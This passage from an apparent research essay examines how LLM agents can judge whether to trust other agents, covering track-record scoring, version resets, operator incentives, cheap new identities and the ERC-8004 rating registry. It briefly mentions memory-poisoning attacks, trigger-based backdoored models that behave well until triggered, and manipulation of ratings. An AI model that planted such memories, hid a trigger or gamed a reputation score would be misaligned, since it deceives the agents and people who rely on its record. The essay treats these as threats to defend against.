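Code then adds one outcome to the helper's record in that domain, unless nobody verified the result. It discounts old evidence and uses partial pooling to borrow evidence from other domains, starting from how well agents usually do at the task. Fabricated results go into a separate record that can lower trust in several domains at once. In the running example, if contracts are generally harder than queries, the helper's score for contract summaries is 0.54, as calculated earlier.

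The decision step receives the score for the relevant domain, the number of direct outcomes behind it, the possible loss and the cost of a check. With $40 at stake and a $10 check, the threshold is 0.75 and the helper's score is 0.54, so the coordinator should check the helper's summary. If the summary is right, the score rises to 0.59, ignoring the discount for age. Code can make this comparison, which ensures that the score is used. In a negotiation, where a vote depends on much more than trust, the model has to decide and needs guidance along with the score.

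Starting from the usual success rate on contracts also limits the attack that Xia and Wang describe. If agents average 0.85 on queries and 0.55 on contracts, an agent with a perfect query record and no contract summaries would start at no more than 0.70 for contracts. That is still higher than the helper's score and high enough to skip a $10 check when only $30 is at stake, so the code should require a check until the agent has some direct results on contracts.

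| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The LLM reports observations and code computes the score | *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* found good rankings in one kind of negotiation, but did not test whether the scores work as probabilities |
| Separate scores for each kind of task | Feng and colleagues and Xia and Wang found gains, using benchmark results instead of an LLM's reports |
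| Borrowing evidence between domains | Xia and Wang found a small gain with real agents, and a way to exploit it |
| Guidance on using the score | In TASMAN, large gains for Grok in one setting and smaller or no clear gains elsewhere |
| Exact probabilities for the decision step | Chu and Huang found that supplying them changed few decisions |
| An LLM sorts jobs into domains | Not tested in these studies |

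CADMAS-CTX (2026) may be the closest published design. According to Chu and colleagues, it keeps separate estimates of each agent's ability in different contexts and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates when delegating.

Sorting jobs into domains is the riskiest of the untested steps, because no formula can correct a wrong label. If the LLM files the job of extracting a payment total from a contract under "database queries", a failure on that job will lower the wrong score. The test that crosses domain and stakes could measure how much this matters. An evaluator would give one group of agents a mixed log of past jobs and another group the record built from that log, and compare the groups' leakage scores and regret.

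## What a track record is worth when agents can change

A track record is useful only if the agent that does the next job resembles the agent that earned the record. An operator can replace a helper's language model, rewrite its instructions or wipe its memory without changing its name. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation therefore cannot work for LLM agents. If that is right, a coordinator gains little by counting a helper's 45 correct queries.

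### The case against reputation

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Others observe what an agent does and record it, the record affects how much work the agent gets, and the prospect of losing work keeps the agent honest. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reputation needs someone who has a lasting identity, whose past behaviour predicts their future behaviour, who suffers from a bad name and who can't cheaply get a new one.
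2. An LLM agent has no lasting identity. It is an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory, and each part can change while the name stays the same.
3. Its behaviour is not continuous, because its character comes from its training and instructions, and a new prompt can change it.
4. It is not sensitive to sanctions. The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, and its operator can erase whatever it has stored about a punishment.
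5. Starting afresh costs almost nothing, because anyone can delete an agent and launch an identical one in seconds.
6. A score attached to an agent's name therefore neither predicts what the agent will do nor gives it a reason to behave well.

They compare such a score to a credit rating for a person with dissociative identity disorder, where different personalities may act under one name.

Hu and colleagues draw some of their evidence from other researchers' experiments. Assigning a persona to a model can make its output up to six times as toxic, and therapy-style conversations make models drift from their trained character about seven times as fast. One attack planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. On sanctions, Hu and colleagues imagine someone telling a model that it has been in jail for misconduct. The model may write a contrite reply,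 but it loses the lesson when the conversation is reset.

The paper appeared in May 2026 and, as of early December, seems to have drawn no published reply.

### Predicting and deterring

A track record can help a trustor predict an agent's work, and it can give someone a reason to do good work. Hu and colleagues recognize both functions but list eight conditions for the loop as a whole, several of which matter only for the second function, deterrence.

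| Condition | To predict good work | To encourage good work |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The agent's configuration must stay similar | Whoever controls the agent must stay the same |
| Continuous behaviour | Needed | Needed, or buyers would ignore the record |
| Repeated dealings | Enough past outcomes to count | Enough future business to lose |
| Memory | The trustor's records are enough | Whoever controls the agent must know the record matters |
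| Observable behaviour | Needed | Needed |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Not needed | Needed in the agent or its operator |
| Costly new identities | Not needed if strangers start with a suitable base rate | Needed |
| Others learning from a punishment | Not needed | Helpful |

A coordinator can learn that a helper answers nine in ten queries correctly even if the helper has no fear or memory. The value of that record depends on whether the next query goes to a similar configuration. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between delegating to a sub-agent whose capabilities are fully known, to an agent that has already earned trust, and to a new one. A company that runs its own helper knows when it has changed the prompt, so the premise about identity is a weak objection to relying on a track record there. It is a much stronger objection on an open market. Hu and colleagues partly accept this,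 since they attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated LLM agents, to its persistent identities, stable configurations and lack of attackers.

An agent doesn't have to behave identically every time for its track record to be useful. Beta reputation allows for some failures and requires only a fairly stable success rate. Hu and colleagues criticize Jøsang and Ismail for assuming that behaviour follows a fixed probability distribution, but beta reputation includes a forgetting factor for trustees that change. If a model drifts during long conversations, the coordinator can treat long and short conversations as separate domains.

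Hu and colleagues take their main empirical support from *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), which proposes ways to measure whether an agent keeps a stable identity over time. Hu and colleagues report a score of 0.0 on one of these measures, identifiability. But a coordinator needs to predict success, which identifiability doesn't measure. A helper that described itself differently in every session could still answer 90% of its queries correctly.

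Some researchers argue that, for any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, a prompt exists that will trigger it. This limits what a track record can show. Fifty correct queries on a company's own data are little evidence of what a helper agent would do after reading a document written by an attacker. Deliberate deception is harder still to deal with. Researchers have trained models that behave well until they encounter a trigger, and no number of good results without the trigger would expose such a model.

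Copying agents makes prediction easier, because a coordinator can combine the outcomes of identical copies into one record, although Hu and colleagues consider copying another problem for reputation.

### Tying the record to a version

Hu and colleagues would link an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This undercuts their broader conclusion, because keeping a reputation between resets only makes sense if it is informative. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which replacing the software behind an advertised service cancels the earlier evidence and forces a new check. Claims also expire after a set time.

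When most updates change little, discarding an agent's whole record after each one throws away useful evidence. The coordinator can instead treat the old version as a related domain and use partial pooling. If past updates have typically moved an agent's success rate by about 0.1, the pooling formula gives the helper's old query record the same weight as about nine outcomes. The table shows the results if the coordinator then checks the first five queries after an update.

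| Treatment of the old record (45 of 50 right) | Trust just after the update | If all five are right | If only two are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in full | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Count it as nine outcomes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Discard it | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

If $40 is at stake and a check costs $10, checking is worthwhile only when the probability of a correct answer is below 0.75. After three errors in five queries, a coordinator that still gave the agent's past record full weight would stop checking, while one that had reduced that weight would continue. The first few checks after an update are worth more than usual, because an unnoticed decline would affect every later query.

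The reset should also be limited to the skills that the change could affect. New instructions for summarizing contracts are no reason to discard the helper's record on writing queries, just as the software change in Chu and Huang's scheduling task affected only one type of job. A new underlying model could affect both summarizing and query writing.

An agent's memory is hard to version because it changes with every job. If each change counted as a new version, no version would have more than one outcome. Hu and colleagues list questions like this, about how finely to define a configuration, as unsolved. A coordinator could treat ordinary additions to memory as part of the same version and reset the track record only when someone edits or wipes the memory, though this would miss memories planted by an attacker.

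When agents belong to different companies, the coordinator also has to find out that an agent has changed. The operator may not announce the change, and may not even know about it if the model supplier made it. Cryptographic proofs of an agent's configuration could help, and Hu and colleagues consider them the most serious current effort. Until such proofs are common, a coordinator can check for changes by occasionally slipping in jobs with known answers.

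### Punishing the operator

The premise about sanctions has some experimental support. In Erlei and Meub's markets, being recognizable did not make self-interested LLM sellers more honest. Instructions to care about fairness had much more effect. Operators write such instructions, and an operator that loses customers has a reason to change them, whether or not the prospect of losing customers affects the model's own behavior.

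Hu and colleagues respond to the comparison with corporations by saying that a company's reputation works because its shareholders, executives and employees suffer when it is damaged. An agent's reputation works the same way if its operator loses money when that reputation is damaged. They accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences, but they worry about long chains of delegation, where the responsible person may have little control, and about agents that no longer have an owner. A coordinator can decline to use such an agent for anything important, or ask for a deposit first.

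Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when reputation is enough to keep an operator honest. A good reputation brings in more business, which makes it more valuable to keep, but also puts more money within the agent's reach. If we leave out the cost of doing good work and of tying up a deposit, the immediate gain from cheating is:

(share it can steal − fee − deposit rate) × value handled − cost of restarting

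Suppose an agent handles $1,000, could steal 60% of it, earns a 5% fee for honest work and can restart for $50. After paying for the restart, its operator makes $500 more by cheating than by working honestly. The operator will stay honest only if the agent's current reputation is worth at least $500 more in future profit than a fresh start. If the agent handles $10,000, the figure rises to $5,450. A deposit of 30% of the value handled, which the operator forfeits if it cheats, reduces it to $2,450. But deposits also tie up honest operators' money, which makes honest work less profitable.

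Gatta and colleagues also compare two consequences of being caught in fraud. If the agent keeps its name, a bad rating lowers its score but leaves its long history in place. If the fraud makes the name unusable, the operator loses both the score and the history and must rebuild from almost nothing. One bad rating among hundreds is a weak punishment, so buyers need a reliable way to connect proven misconduct with the name.

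### The price of cheap new names

The remaining premise, that a fresh start is easy, is the hardest to dispute, and the problem is older than LLMs. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed it for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gains 2 and the other loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

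If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players will punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names at will, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The group can deter this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. A cheat who takes a new name then loses as much as they gained by cheating, so established players have no reason to cheat one another.

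The dues apply to honest newcomers too. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the group loses about 5% of the possible benefit from cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Everyone could instead stop cooperating after any act of cheating, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for good.

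The same problem affects a coordinator that uses beta scores. An agent with one success and five failures scores 0.25, but under a new name it would score 0.50. The coordinator can remove this advantage by starting all strangers at 0.25. An honest newcomer would then need five successes in a row, instead of three, before the coordinator could stop checking its $40 summaries. If the newcomer is right 90% of the time, those five checks would cost $50 and prevent an average of $20 in errors.

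Giving newcomers low-value work first, as in graduated authority, limits the damage they can do. Friedman and Resnick find that starting slowly like this wastes more than having newcomers pay dues to established players, but they assume all players have the same abilities. Real agents differ in ability, so early jobs also help show which newcomers are capable.

Entry fees are another option, but a fee high enough to deter a rich operator may keep out a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one pseudonym per community, which restores nearly full cooperation in their model. With the right encryption, even the intermediary can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to operators, since an agent's software can be copied. It would also have to decide how wide a community is. If each domain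 were a separate community, an operator caught inventing query results could start with a clean record in contracts.

### Records that travel with the agent

A portable record would let an agent entering one market show what it has done in another. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed credentials for this purpose. A credential might state that an agent passed a firm's test of summarizing contracts. The firm signs the credential digitally, so other agents can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it.

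An issuer can make a credential as domain-specific as it likes, and could also state the largest loss for which it would vouch. But a signature doesn't make a statement true, so the coordinator still needs referral trust in the issuer. An agent can also show its good credentials and leave out its failures. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework rather than a working system, so there is no evidence from use.

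*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests separate reputation profiles for tasks such as code review and creative writing, along with "negative credentials" that record misbehaviour. These would follow an agent only as long as it kept its name. *AgentReputation* (2026) likewise proposes records that depend on context and on how the work was verified, but lists newcomers without a record as an open problem.

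The best-documented public system is ERC-8004, which stores agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025. They wanted "security proportional to value at risk", with customer ratings for jobs like ordering pizza and stronger checks for jobs like medical diagnosis. The rating rules changed between that draft, a later draft in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, and the version in use that Xiong and colleagues studied.

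| | First draft | Later draft | Version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Optional whole number | 0 to 100 | Almost any number, positive or negative |
| Domain | Optional skill and task labels | Two free-form tags, with optional skill and task labels in a linked file | Two free-form tags, with optional task and tool labels in a linked file |
| Stakes | No field, but optional proof of payment | No field, but optional proof of payment | No field, but optional proof of payment |
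| Who can rate an agent | Clients it has authorized | Clients it has authorized | Anyone except its owner and operators |

None of the three versions records what a failure would have cost. Proof of payment could show the price of a job, but an error in a $5 contract summary can cause a $10,000 loss. The tags could separate queries from contracts, but reviewers don't have to use the same tag for the same kind of work.

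The drafts' authorization rule keeps strangers from posting ratings, but a dishonest agent could authorize only its friends. According to Ethereum's draft, fake clients could still inflate ratings. The version in use bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

Under *ERC-8004*, an agent's registry entry is a transferable token, so its owner can sell the agent's name along with its ratings. In the online discussion of the proposal, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover its underlying language model, even though a different model could behave very differently.

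By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined had 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* separately found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents had no clients.

The agents had received about 155,000 ratings, but these are easy to manipulate. The system's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can move it to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Posting a rating typically cost between $0.003 and $0.06. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more perfect score would lift the typical agent's average to 90. On the Base blockchain, 87% of rated agents had ratings only from reviewers whom Xiong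 and colleagues flagged as coordinated.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each funding source. They also suggest that influencing a score should cost more when more value depends on it. The registry for independent checks, intended for high-stakes work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

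*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a more careful system called Cairn. Raters use a common scoring guide, and Cairn combines their ratings with a beta model that gives older ratings less weight. In a field study of 5,000 agents, the guide distinguished one agent from another. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a high rating predicts good work on the next job.

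*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that higher trust between LLM agents improved task success but also led them to disclose more than the task required. A coordinator that finds an agent through a public registry should therefore share only what the first job needs.
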